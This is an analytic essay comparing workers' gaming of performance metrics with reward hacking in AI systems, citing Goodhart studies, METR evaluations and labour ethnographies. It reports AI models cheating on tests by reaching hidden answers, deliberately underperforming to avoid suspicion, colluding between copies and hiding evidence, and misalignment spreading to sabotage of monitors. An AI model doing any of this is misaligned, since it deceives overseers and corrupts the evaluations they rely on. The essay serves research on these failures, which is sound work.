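Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same rise and fall in thousands of small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching paths, where they knew the true reward exactly. As they optimised a proxy with increasing pressure, the true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3 per cent of experiments. In the rest, it was highest under full pressure. The percentage depends on which worlds and proxies they included, so it isn't an estimate of how often real AI objectives fail. But because the drop didn't always occur, the premise needs a qualifier such as "often" or "sometimes".

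The geometric explanation represents every possible policy as a point inside a many-sided solid, and the proxy as a direction. Optimisation moves in that direction until it reaches a wall, then slides along the wall in whatever direction still raises the proxy. If the proxy and the goal point in roughly the same direction, the first stretch improves both, but sliding along the wall can raise the proxy while harming the goal. A picker has reached such a wall when they have no wasted movements left to cut and can go faster only by skipping the damage check.

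This suggests stopping before true reward starts to fall. Karwowski and colleagues devised a stopping rule for a designer who can put an upper bound on how far the proxy's direction might be from the goal's. The rule prevented the drop in every experiment, but it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of true reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops whenever harm is possible rather than when harm occurs.

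Whether fully optimising a proxy leaves things worse than before also depends on the starting point. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which resources are limited and a proxy omits some of the things that matter. As a system maximises the proxy, everything the proxy omits falls to its lowest possible level. Neth points out that this isn't always harmful overall.

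In his example, the true value is x + y, where x and y are both at least zero and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy counts only x. Here x can stand for speed and y for care.

| Start | True value at the start | After maximising speed | True value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 3, care 3 | 6 | Speed 4.25, care 0 | 4.25 |
| Speed 2, care 2 | 4 | Speed 4.25, care 0 | 4.25 |

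A workplace already doing well loses by chasing speed, while a slack one gains slightly. If a rule kept care at 2 or more, the same pressure would end at speed 4 and care 2, for a total of 6, and the good workplace would lose nothing. Laws that forbid quotas from cutting into breaks set a similar limit.

Smooth curves may also be misleading. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some cases they describe, the true reward collapsed suddenly while the proxy kept rising, so small steps up to that point would have given little warning.

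### A test result that depends on how cheating counts

Recent models can do what the models of 2022 apparently could not. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests models on more than 100 software tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

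In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited flaws in the test environment or used strategies that the task ruled out. In some runs, for instance, it obtained test material that it wasn't supposed to see. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave an estimated task length of about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours.

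The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, though the model and its answers are the same. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measure. The lowest could be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had tried them honestly, or too high if METR missed some cheating. METR thought, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, which makes 270 hours hard to believe.

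METR detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. This is weak support for the claim that more capable systems find more ways to raise a score. METR did not vary the pressure on the model, and it says the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how much a model cheats. The tests also don't show whether training had rewarded similar behaviour.

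METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate the problem, and it also acknowledges cases of cheating in its documentation for the model (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*).

### One phenomenon or several

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious claim for the analogy in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. They argue that failures of worker metrics and AI objectives are cases of a single phenomenon, "proxy failure", which also occurs in brains and in evolution.

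In their account, a regulator, such as a company, a training procedure or a population of peahens choosing mates, has a goal and uses a proxy to reward or select agents. Pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and there are ways to raise it that are at least partly independent of the goal. Neither condition requires intent. They suggest that dopamine signals in the brain serve as a proxy for how valuable an action is, and that an addictive drug raises the signal without raising the value.

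They say a proxy may hold up if the goal directly causes it, as with animal signals that can't be faked. Pressure on the regulator also limits failure, as when a firm's targets lose it money in the market. They expect more failure in more complex systems, which offer more ways to raise the proxy without advancing the goal, but say that nobody has yet tested this rigorously.

The journal published 20 commentaries with the article, and several disputed what counts as a goal. Nonacs argued that a peahen's true goal is successful offspring, and that a showy mate serves it because her sons will be attractive too. On that view, the peacock's tail hasn't failed as a proxy. Pernu objected that it is misleading to describe things without minds as having goals or being agents, and wanted the theory restated in terms of control systems. Bartlett, by contrast, objected that the article relied too heavily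 on selection and gave too little weight to goal-directed behaviour in evolution. A commentary on drug research accepted the theory for that field but doubted that its central idea, a pressure that makes the proxy worse, would extend to other kinds of research without a more general account.

John and colleagues reply that proxy failure is always relative to a chosen regulator, goal and agent, and that no choice is uniquely correct. This answers Nonacs, but if an analyst can turn a failure into a success by naming a different goal, the theory can't be wrong about any particular case until someone specifies the goal. The difficulty is smaller for workers and AI systems than for peahens, because a person set the task and can usually say what it was for. It still arises, as it did when people argued over whether Amazon's token leaderboard had succeeded.

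### Likenesses that illustrate and likenesses that predict

Pairs of similar cases are easy to find.

| Weakness | Workers | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Points are available without progress | Staff at the Chinese device maker sent pointless queries to reach 200 | A boat in a racing game circled to collect bonus items instead of following the course |
| The checker sees only a record or an image | Clerks in Phoenix changed dates so that long waits appeared as zero | A robot moved between the camera and an object, which made it seem to have grasped it |
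| A sign of quality stops being one at high values | The top token counts at Meta mostly reflected how many agents were running | Language models wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones |
| Test material is within reach | Teachers in Chicago altered pupils' answer sheets | GPT-5.6 Sol obtained material that the test was meant to hide |

The pairs in the table illustrate the argument and help explain it to someone who knows warehouses better than software. They can't test it, because they were chosen for their similarity. Like a picker's story about double scanning, a list of AI failures also leaves out the objectives that worked.

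Skalse's proof, Gao's curves and METR's figures directly support the claim that AI objectives can fail, so that claim doesn't need evidence from workers. The worker evidence is a useful guide to AI only if it leads to predictions that researchers haven't yet tested and that could turn out to be false.

Metrics for workers seem to degrade fastest when they are easy to fake and no independent record exists. If the same is true of AI, a model trained against a grader with a known weakness should lose more true performance than the same model trained against a sounder grader that is equally accurate at the start. Researchers could run that comparison while holding everything else constant, which employers can rarely do.

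Fixing one flaw in a metric can also shift the gaming elsewhere. Truck drivers who could no longer falsify their hours drove faster, and job-training centres moved their attention to the new follow-up date. A developer who repairs a flaw in a grader should therefore expect the model to exploit a different one, and should measure the goal again as well as check that the old trick has stopped.

Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting fresh judgements and training a new reward model in each of k rounds would raise the final gold score by βd log k, assuming that α and β stay the same from round to round. This assumption is worth checking, because managers at the training centres learned how each new measure worked.

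The fall in filler queries at the Chinese company can't be used to forecast a language model's behaviour, and no workplace study has measured a metric under enough levels of pressure to draw a curve like Gao's. Evidence that greater ability makes gaming worse is mixed so far. The 2022 comparison of model sizes goes against it, while METR's results loosely support it.

The analogy may be most useful for interpreting an apparent drop in gaming. An employer who detects fewer faked keystrokes than last year can't tell whether staff have stopped faking them or learned to hide it. METR has the same concern about AI. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice, and said it might worry more about a later model that showed far less misconduct, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which the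 model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR says an outside test before release can't establish whether a model that shows less misconduct really misbehaves less, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

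## Where workers and AI systems differ

Evidence from workers understates the problem of gaming in AI systems if these systems game metrics more than workers do, or if their gaming is harder to stop. It overstates the problem if they game metrics less, or if developers have remedies that employers lack.

### What workers bring to the job

A warehouse picker who wants a healthy back lifts some boxes properly even though nobody measures how she lifts. A system trained only for speed has no such reason, so evidence from workers understates how much AI systems will neglect anything their objective leaves out. But outside goals also tempt people to cheat. A parcel driver may scan early to get home sooner, and a system with no goals outside the job has no reason to do that, so the same evidence probably overstates how much AI systems will shirk.

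Professional and social norms mostly restrain people. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a robot that knocks over a vase while carrying boxes with a person hired to do the same job. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but she walks round them because she assumes it implicitly forbids breaking things. If she broke one, she might have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed. Language models have far more information about such norms than that robot, but they don't always follow them.

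METR can compare people and models directly because it pays people to attempt its test tasks and gives them a financial incentive to score well. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports only one known case of a person cheating in the way models did. On one of these tasks, OpenAI's o3 eventually cheated in every run. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them. But it suggests that systems without workers' scruples will cheat more than evidence from workers would lead us to expect.

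Fatigue limits how much a person can search for loopholes or inflate a count. Software doesn't get tired, so the evidence from workers also understates how much gaming to expect from AI systems in this respect.

Fear of dismissal can cause gaming or deter it. It led clerks in Phoenix to falsify dates, and it probably stops some office workers from buying mouse jigglers. A model faces no dismissal, and METR points out that it gets no reward for its scores on METR's tests. It cheats there because it learned to cheat in training. When the Chinese device maker halved its query target, filler fell within months, but a model keeps its learned behaviour when its developer stops rewarding it after training. The worker evidence therefore overstates how well lowering the stakes would work for models.

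Workers can also quit or organise, which limits how far an employer can push a bad target. A system in training can do neither, so its designer can optimise a bad objective for longer before meeting resistance.

### Search, copies and resets

Suppose one in 10,000 ideas for raising a score is a workable exploit. A picker who tries ten new ideas a year has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding one. If 1,000 pickers each try ten, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent, but whoever finds the exploit may keep it to herself. A training run with a million attempts should find an exploit about 100 times, and each success makes exploits more likely in every later copy of the system. Evidence from workers is therefore far too optimistic as a guide to how often AI systems will find and repeat exploits.

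Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so ten copies are likely to miss a fault that one of ten human inspectors may notice. Copies can also coordinate. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models exploited one of the company's internal software systems for over two months, at first to pass messages to one another.

Developers can inspect and retrain AI models in ways that employers can't inspect and retrain workers. An employer can't send the same picker through the same shift 20 times with different instructions, or read her thoughts while she works. METR wrote a classifier to look for cheating in o3's chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. OpenAI ran the classifier on a sample of METR's past queries, and the notes it flagged did contain reasoning about exploits. A developer can also repair a faulty grader,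 the program that scores a model's work, and retrain the model from an earlier version that never learned the exploit. Employers can't undo what workers have learned in this way, and the machinists in Roy's shop remembered every price cut.

The evidence from workers therefore makes gaming by AI systems look harder to detect and fix than it is, but less so if developers train against the gaming they detect. Rogero notes that models trained this way can learn to disguise their reasoning and still cheat. Al McCann did much the same when he worked slowly in front of the foreman.

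### Choosing to game and learning to game

A picker who scans an item twice has decided to game the target, whereas reinforcement learning can spread the same behaviour without any decision.

Suppose a system is trained to write programs that pass a set of tests. In 1 per cent of attempts, it happens to write a program that cheats by recognising the tests and printing the expected answers. These programs always pass. Each round of training then multiplies the frequency of cheating and honest attempts in proportion to how often each kind passes. If honest attempts pass 20 per cent of the time, the ratio of cheating to honest attempts grows fivefold each round.

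| Rounds of training | Share of cheating if honest attempts pass 20% of the time | Share of cheating if they pass 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 5% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 20% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 86% | 2.4% |

Real training is more complicated, and honest attempts should improve over time. But the example explains why cheating may spread faster on hard tasks, where honest work rarely earns a reward. According to Rogero, Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions.

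Employers also select for behavior, as AI training does. If careless lifters are faster, a warehouse that dismisses its slowest pickers will end up with more careless lifters, even if no one changes how they lift. But turnover takes months or years, while training can go through many rounds of selection much sooner. Evidence from workers therefore understates how quickly selection can spread gaming in AI systems. The threat of punishment is also a weaker deterrent when no one is weighing the risk.

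In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models before and after reinforcement learning. Some of their eight settings resemble office work. In one, a customer service agent has to give each customer a link to rate the agent, and games the metric by leaving the link out more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. In another, a sales agent can reach its quarterly quota only by logging invalid sales.

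In four pairs of models, the one with more reinforcement learning gamed 32 to 170 per cent more often than its partner. The average increase was 43 per cent in settings without coding and 301 per cent in coding, which makes up a large part of the training. Selection would produce this pattern, but some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat, so part of the increase comes from greater ability.

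### Exploiting a flaw knowingly

Recent models can often identify an exploit as unwanted. METR showed o3 a cheating plan the model had produced and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention. The model answered "no" every time.

METR also varied the instructions on one task and ran each version 20 times. The model planned to cheat in 16 runs with the original wording, 16 when told not to cheat, 14 when told not to reward hack, and 19 when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. With so few runs, these differences could be chance, but the instructions clearly didn't solve the problem. The model's answers about its plan are weaker evidence because it gave them afterwards. They show that it could recognise the exploit as unwanted, but it may not have considered this when it acted.

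*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on data-analysis tasks with optional shortcuts. In one task, the same users appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a user's past results instead of learning a general rule. Looking up results raised the public score but was useless for new users. Across all tasks, AI judges classified 57 per cent of runs as reward hacking.

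In half the runs, agents were told only to get the best score, with no warning about shortcuts. An agent that took this literally is like the picker who believes her count reflects what her employer really wants. The other half included a rule against shortcuts, but agents still hacked in 54 per cent of those runs, compared with 60 per cent without the rule. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the fall.

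Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88 per cent of the hacked runs that both judges agreed on. Agents that were aware of the shortcut didn't always disapprove of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned whether the shortcut was valid in 35 per cent of its hacked runs, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in only 1 per cent and usually presented the shortcut as a success.

Better evidence comes from changing what a model believes about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) further trained two copies of a version of o3 from late in its training, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. Each copy then had to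 either break a promise to a supervisor or leave its task unfinished.

The copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the other copy. If the model had been following OpenAI's leaders, the other copy would have broken its promise more often. In a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. None of these versions had gone through safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

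Training may begin by reinforcing particular tricks, but it can also reinforce a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. A model with that habit adjusts its behavior to what it predicts the grader will reward, much as a worker adjusts to a known target. This narrows the difference between workers, who choose to game a metric, and AI systems, whose gaming is selected by training.

### Does reward hacking spread to other behaviour?

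In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how learning to reward hack affects a model's other behaviour, using the kind of reinforcement learning that companies use for their products. According to Rogero's summary, learning to hack drastically increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this misalignment from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

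Anthropic had more success when it changed how it described the hacking to the model. In "inoculation prompting", developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model can still learn to hack, but hacking is now consistent with its instructions and leads to much less of the other bad behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) emphasises that the method is simple, requiring only a change to the prompts. Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why it works.

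*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same pattern in a separate test. Misalignment rose when models began to reward hack, but it did not rise in models that never learned to hack. Models that learned to hack with permission scored about the same on misalignment as models that never hacked. Using documents to teach a model beforehand that hacking is compatible with good behaviour did not protect it in the same way, even though the model then expressed that belief.

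A model that behaves well on ordinary tests can still misbehave on other prompts, though. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on harmless conversations mixed with 20 per cent insecure code. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for a code-like format. Inoculated models could also misbehave when a prompt resembled the original permission, even if it meant the opposite. The effect was smaller when models learned from their own answers or from examples that included reasoning, which is closer to Anthropic's method.

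Crowding out in people resembles the AI results in some ways. The fine in Haifa may have changed what lateness meant to parents, and the laundry's attendance prize damaged work it didn't cover. In the AI studies, too, the meaning of a rewarded act seems to matter, and the damage spreads to other behavior.

But crowding out can follow from rewarding honest work, whereas the models acquired harmful behaviour after training rewarded them for cheating. A closer parallel would be an employee who is promoted for fraud and concludes that fraud is the way to get ahead. The crowding-out studies didn't test cases like this, so they can't be used to predict how far misalignment will spread.

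The remedy doesn't transfer back to workplaces either. An employer who announced that faking was fine would probably get more of it. By contrast, one clerk in Phoenix said she stopped entering false dates when a supervisor called it "cheating".

### Underperforming on purpose

Roy's workmates held back output to protect their piece price. AI researchers call it "sandbagging" when a system deliberately performs below its ability on a test. Developers worry about it because they use test results to decide which precautions a model needs.

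Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation for its Mythos model. The model gained access to answers it wasn't supposed to see, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The machinists also stopped at a figure they thought was safe, but they did so to hide how fast they could work, not to hide cheating.

The ratchet, in which good performance raises the next target, gives a worker a reason to hold back only if she'll still be in the job when the target rises. A model that keeps no memory of a test and has no stake in the next one gains nothing by holding back, so evidence from workers overstates this risk for such systems. A system does have a reason to hold back if it has learned that high scores lead to tighter restrictions or retraining, and it acts to avoid them.

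A low score can also come from a lack of ability or a badly designed test. METR (2025) built a collection of labelled test runs, including examples of sandbagging and reward hacking, to check how reliably its monitoring software detects them. This should help with detection, but it can't show how common these behaviours are, because the runs were chosen to include them.

### What principal-agent theory can say about AI

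Economists have long studied how a principal can get an agent to serve the principal's goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield start from an ideal contract that specifies the agent's reward for every action in every situation. Real contracts fall short, partly because courts can't verify some of what matters. AI designers face similar problems because they overlook situations, lack the resources to specify everything, and want some things that no known method can teach. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that bad reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

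They also apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model to a self-driving car. A designer can reward speed easily but courtesy to other drivers only unreliably. She may get better driving by weakening the reward for speed, just as the picker's employer did best with a small bonus or none.

The theory fits AI systems less well when it comes to motives. A worker has her own interests, and pay gives her a reason to serve someone else's. An AI system starts with no such interests, and its designer wants it to share the human goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a conflict still arises once the stated reward differs from what people want. For human agents, economists sometimes propose selling the business to the agent, who then bears all the gains and losses. The equivalent for AI would be to give the system the true human goal, which designers don't know how to do.

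*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends principal-agent theory to AI systems that delegate work to one another, arguing that the usual conditions, hidden information and conflicting goals, are present there too. If so, a system that checks its subordinates' work may be as poorly placed to catch false results as a contractor who earns a bonus from those results.

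People disagree about whether the theory is reassuring. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has warned of AI systems that game whatever standard people apply to them, gain influence, and eventually take control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that this scenario doesn't fit the large literature on agency failures.

Principal-agent models offer limited reassurance about AI systems because they usually leave out the sources of danger. In most of them, the principal knows every action the agent could take, so the agent can't surprise her. Few include an agent more capable than the principal, and most assume that courts can enforce the contract. Small changes in assumptions also change the results considerably.

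Christiano's scenario also doesn't require a large loss in any one job. AI systems could keep a little from each of many jobs and use their combined influence later. Standard models estimate how much an agent can extract from a job but not what it does with the gains, so they give little evidence for or against his fear. New models with a weaker principal could still be useful.

### Which worker findings carry over

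Findings about workers should transfer to AI systems when they depend on the metric rather than on the person. A score that is easy to fake and has no independent check is vulnerable whoever is trying to raise it. METR found o3 cheating over 43 times more often on one set of tasks than on another, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring program, though the tasks also differed in difficulty. AI systems should also resemble workers in finding new ways to game a metric when someone closes a loophole. Rogero reports that when the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain commands that agents had used to cheat, the agents tried others. AI systems should also neglect unmeasured tasks wherever these compete with measured ones, because the objective leaves them out.

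Findings that depend on human lives and feelings should not transfer to AI systems. Employers on the freelance site inflated ratings partly to avoid hurting someone's income, but a person who marks down an AI answer doesn't have to worry about the AI's income. Estimates of how monitoring affects stress, or how a fine affects goodwill, are weak evidence about a system trained in a different way. The effect of lowering the stakes shouldn't transfer either, unless the developer also retrains the model.

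It is too early to judge whether explicit rules work as well on models as on people. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that forbidding the specific exploit nearly eliminated false sales but helped less in coding, and the general rule in *BAITBENCH* barely helped. It is also unclear how a model's ability affects cheating. Rogero lists two comparisons in which more capable models generally cheated more, each with an exception for one company's models, and a third in which they cheated less. There are too few known cases of deliberate underperformance to show how often it happens or whether fear of higher targets ever causes it.

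## Resistance to an unfair measure or a misaligned agent

AI researchers usually call a system misaligned when it pursues something other than what its designer intended. Most workers are misaligned in this sense for part of every day. A warehouse picker wants to finish earlier and strain her back less, while her employer wants more parcels. Both have a legitimate interest in how she spends her shift, and her job is a compromise between them.

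Whether a worker does wrong by gaming a metric depends on the standard used to judge her. Her employer will probably judge her by its own goal. She might prefer to be judged by the agreed terms of the job, which cover what she promised to do and what she kept for herself, such as her breaks. An outsider might consider the interests of everyone affected, including customers and colleagues who had no say in the contract.

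| Case | Employer's goal | Agreed terms | Interests of everyone affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picker has a colleague keep her scanner active while she uses the toilet | Loses a few minutes of picking | Allow the break but probably not the false record | Probably better off |
| A driver declines an order that would lose him money | Suffers, because the passenger waits | Met, if he is free to decline | Depends on the wait |
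| A clerk records a ten-week wait as zero days | Suffers | Broken | Worse off |
| Staff follow every rule literally, so that work slows | Suffers | Disputed | Depends on the grievance and on who bears the delay |

The picker's break is easy to defend, since her employer also needs her fit for work tomorrow, but the false record that hides it is harder to defend. If her colleague shelves a real item under her login, the stock count stays right and only the record of who was working is wrong. If he scans something at random, he may also corrupt the stock count, which other people depend on.

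Suppose the driver is offered $6 for a trip that covers 20 miles, including the drive to the passenger and back. At 35 cents a mile, he would spend $7 to earn $6. A platform that insists he runs his own business has little reason to object when he turns down a job that loses money. But the passenger still waits, and if the next driver accepts to protect his acceptance rate, that driver takes the loss instead.

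Workers who are free to decline work can also lose more by doing so than their contract suggests. *Visible hands*, a study of Uber's rewards programme, argues that drivers who don't behave as Uber wants face more of the market's risk. In its survey of 210 Uber and Lyft drivers, those who rose through the programme moved between 3.5 and 12 percentage points of their working time from Lyft to Uber.

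The clerk fails all three standards because veterans and officials relied on the date she entered. Her fear of a write-up shifts some of the blame to her supervisor but doesn't shorten the veteran's wait.

### Following every rule as a protest

Staff who "work to rule" do exactly what the rule book requires and nothing more. Suppose a depot's rules list 40 checks on a van before each trip. An experienced driver normally makes only the ten that matter most, which takes four minutes. Making all 40 takes her 16 minutes, so over five trips she loses an hour and her parcels arrive late, even though her compliance record is perfect.

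The driver's behavior resembles that of an AI system that satisfies the letter of its objective but misses the purpose, except that she understands the purpose very well. It isn't gaming by the definition used here, because she wants the delay rather than the perfect record.

In 1972, England's Court of Appeal ruled in *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No. 2)* that railway staff broke their contracts by working strictly to the rule book, because they were applying the rules unreasonably to disrupt the trains. On that view, the agreed terms also include an unwritten promise to apply rules sensibly, much as the worker in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example walks round the vase.

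An employer that punishes people for following its rules, though, admits that it relied on them to cut corners. Some of the skipped steps may matter. Amazon's delivery contractors told drivers to hurry through van inspections, and a driver who made every check would have been protecting herself and other road users, whatever she thought of her boss.

### What warehouse workers called "tricks"

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports on two years of ethnography among Amazon warehouse workers. Amazon restricts access to its warehouses, and Cheon and Erickson thought a partnership with the company would have constrained their results, so Cheon followed workers online. From September 2020 she read three worker-run forums, for at least 20 hours a week in the most intensive periods. She also interviewed 16 workers from 16 warehouses in 12 states. Many others refused,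 often because they suspected she worked for Amazon or because they had signed non-disclosure agreements.

Workers described ways to get an easier route, to scan in an order that made them look faster, and to stretch a break by a minute or two. Neighbours sometimes kept each other's stations active. Some people rested on cases of water because their stations had no chairs. One interviewee knew of people who had faked their phone's location to clock in before they arrived.

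Most of those who gave a reason mentioned the rate. "I use a lot of tricks because I'm concerned about my rate," said one, who also resented walking back and forth just to follow the computer's instructions. Another said that his 15-minute break counted against his rate. To average 300 items an hour over two hours with such a break, a picker has to work at 343 an hour the rest of the time. He also complained that the system gave too little credit for large, awkward items, and that his manager would treat 99.6 per cent of the target as underperformance unless he had a good excuse.

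The interviewees thought their own gaming wasn't the only thing distorting the numbers. When scanners logged them out or conveyors stopped, workers had to persuade a manager that the idle time wasn't their fault. One said managers also edited records to hide hours that would make their own figures look bad.

Cheon and Erickson compare the tricks to the game of "making out" that Michael Burawoy described in the machine shop where he worked. A worker who tricks the scanner to protect her rate is resisting the system, but she has also accepted that the rate matters, and management gets the high rate it wanted. Cheon and Erickson call this "consenting resistance" and reserve "non-consenting resistance" for people who refuse to play, for instance by hiding in the restroom or faking their arrival.

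These categories describe a worker's attitude to the game, but they are less useful for deciding whether she harmed anyone. A picker who logs out to escape a route with long walks counts as consenting, yet the software may give that route to a colleague. Someone who breaks the rules by sitting on a case of water does other people almost no harm.

In *Algorithms at Work*, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) use "algoactivism" for both individual and collective resistance to algorithmic control. Cheon and Erickson found little collective resistance. They suggest that individual scores encourage individual tricks, and that Amazon's opposition to unions may discourage organising. Workers planning a slowdown might also avoid discussing it on a public forum. At a food distribution centre that Craig Gent studied, a small group did coordinate slowdowns.

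The study is good evidence of what some workers do and how they justify it. It can't show how common the tricks are, because its interviewees were volunteers from online forums. People also tend to describe their own conduct favorably.

### Drivers who follow the app and drivers who defy it

In *"Making Out" While Driving*, Cameron (2022) looked for similar games among ride-hail drivers. She held 136 interviews with 63 drivers in 23 North American cities and spent 160 hours driving for a platform herself. Some drivers played what she calls a relational game, offering passengers water, phone chargers or a sympathetic ear and tracking their success through their ratings. Others played an efficiency game, in which they tried to earn as much as possible for their time, avoided extras, kept their own records and sometimes manipulated the app.

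Drivers in the relational game tended to feel friendly towards the company, while those in the efficiency game saw it as an adversary. The relational drivers were also chasing a metric, but most of what they did to raise it really improved the ride for passengers.

*The Making of the Good Bad Job* (Cameron, 2024) finds that drivers who follow the app's suggestions and drivers who manipulate it both end up consenting, meaning that they participate actively and enthusiastically in ways that serve the company. For example, a driver may decline several rides in a row to push up the surge price. He feels he has made his own choice, and he stays online, which is one of the company's main objectives, as Cameron explained in Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling*.

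If obedience and defiance both count as consent, it is hard to see what a driver could do, short of quitting, that would count against the theory. *Selling the self* (Cameron, Conzon and Lam, 2025) cites research that the typical Uber driver stays for less than six months. The drivers in Cameron's 2022 study had been driving for 14 months on average when she first met them. She found about half of them by hailing rides, which picks up more of the people who stay, so her sample may make drivers look more content than they are. In *(Relative) Freedom in Algorithms*, she accepts that consent on these platforms is more fragile than earlier theories supposed.

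*Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026) questions whether consent is the right idea, arguing that algorithmic management works through closer surveillance and opaque decisions, unlike the factory Burawoy described in the 1970s. The two accounts may fit different jobs. A driver who dislikes an offer can switch to another app, whereas a warehouse manager can walk up to a worker and scan her badge.

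### Cost, self-defence or information

The best case against gaming starts with the harm it does to honest colleagues. When one worker avoids a long route, the colleague who gets it walks further and records a lower rate, and Amazon then compares the two. False records also make it harder for the firm to plan, and if the firm discovers them, it may watch everyone more closely.

Part of this harm comes from the employer's decision to rank workers against one another. Without that ranking, one worker's hidden toilet break would not push an honest picker towards the slowest five per cent. This is a fair criticism of the ranking, but the colleague with the long route is still worse off.

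Gaming can also be self-defence. A picker who thinks the rate will injure her can complain, quit or quietly make the rate easier to meet. If she gets written up for complaining and can't afford to quit, gaming the rate may be her only bargaining power. The agreed terms also carry less weight if her employer wrote them alone or raised the quota after she started.

But secret gaming is a poor way to bargain, because the employer doesn't know that anyone has objected, sees staff meeting the rate, and has no reason to lower it. Gaming also helps those who know the tricks or have a helpful neighbour. Workers whose jobs the scanners don't track can't use most of the tricks and have to deal with their managers directly.

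Gaming can be evidence that a measure is wrong. If one picker hides her toilet breaks, her manager may blame her, but if most pickers in the warehouse do, the idle-time rule is probably too strict. Roy's machinists, who held back output, knew far more about the piece rates than the people who set them.

This argument is weakest where gaming succeeds, because successful gaming hides the evidence, as the false waiting times did in Phoenix. Open refusal is easier to detect, since a platform can still see declined orders and managers will almost certainly notice a work-to-rule. An employer that wants to know what is wrong with its metric should therefore punish open refusal less severely than false records.

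### When a worse metric leaves people better off

Suppose a picker is absent for five minutes, which costs the employer $4 in lost work. A colleague spends 30 seconds keeping the absent picker's scanner active, which costs the employer another 40 cents. Honest pickers slip slightly in the ranking, which costs them $1 in total.

| | Toilet break | Phone call to pass the time |
|---|---|---|
| Picker's gain | $10.00 | $2.00 |
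| Employer's loss | $4.40 | $4.40 |
| Honest colleagues' loss | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Total | $4.60 gain | $3.40 loss |

The log shows no idle time in either case, so the metric has degraded equally, but the first break makes people better off overall and the second makes them worse off. Gaming the log to take the toilet break is better than obeying a bad rule, but it would be better still if the employer allowed the break, because the gain would be $6 and the log would stay accurate.

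The total counts a dollar's worth of comfort for the picker the same as a dollar's worth of output for the company, which not everyone would accept. A reader who gives more weight to the worse-off party would approve of more of the pickers' gaming, but would still condemn the clerk's false dates because they harm veterans.

A study that finds a weaker link between a metric and its goal shows that the employer has lost information, but that alone doesn't show that the workers or the people they serve were harmed.

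### Contesting a metric openly

A worker can ask her manager to correct a faulty record. The Amazon workers did this regularly, with mixed success, and some thought it helped to be on good terms with the manager. Cameron recommends a formal appeal and says no algorithm should be able to fire someone for missing a quota. Unions can bargain over the quota itself, and some American states now require warehouses to disclose it.

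The most ambitious legal route is the European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024). About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. Under the directive, a worker is presumed to be an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls her work, unless the platform proves otherwise. For contracts already in force on 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date, according to The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

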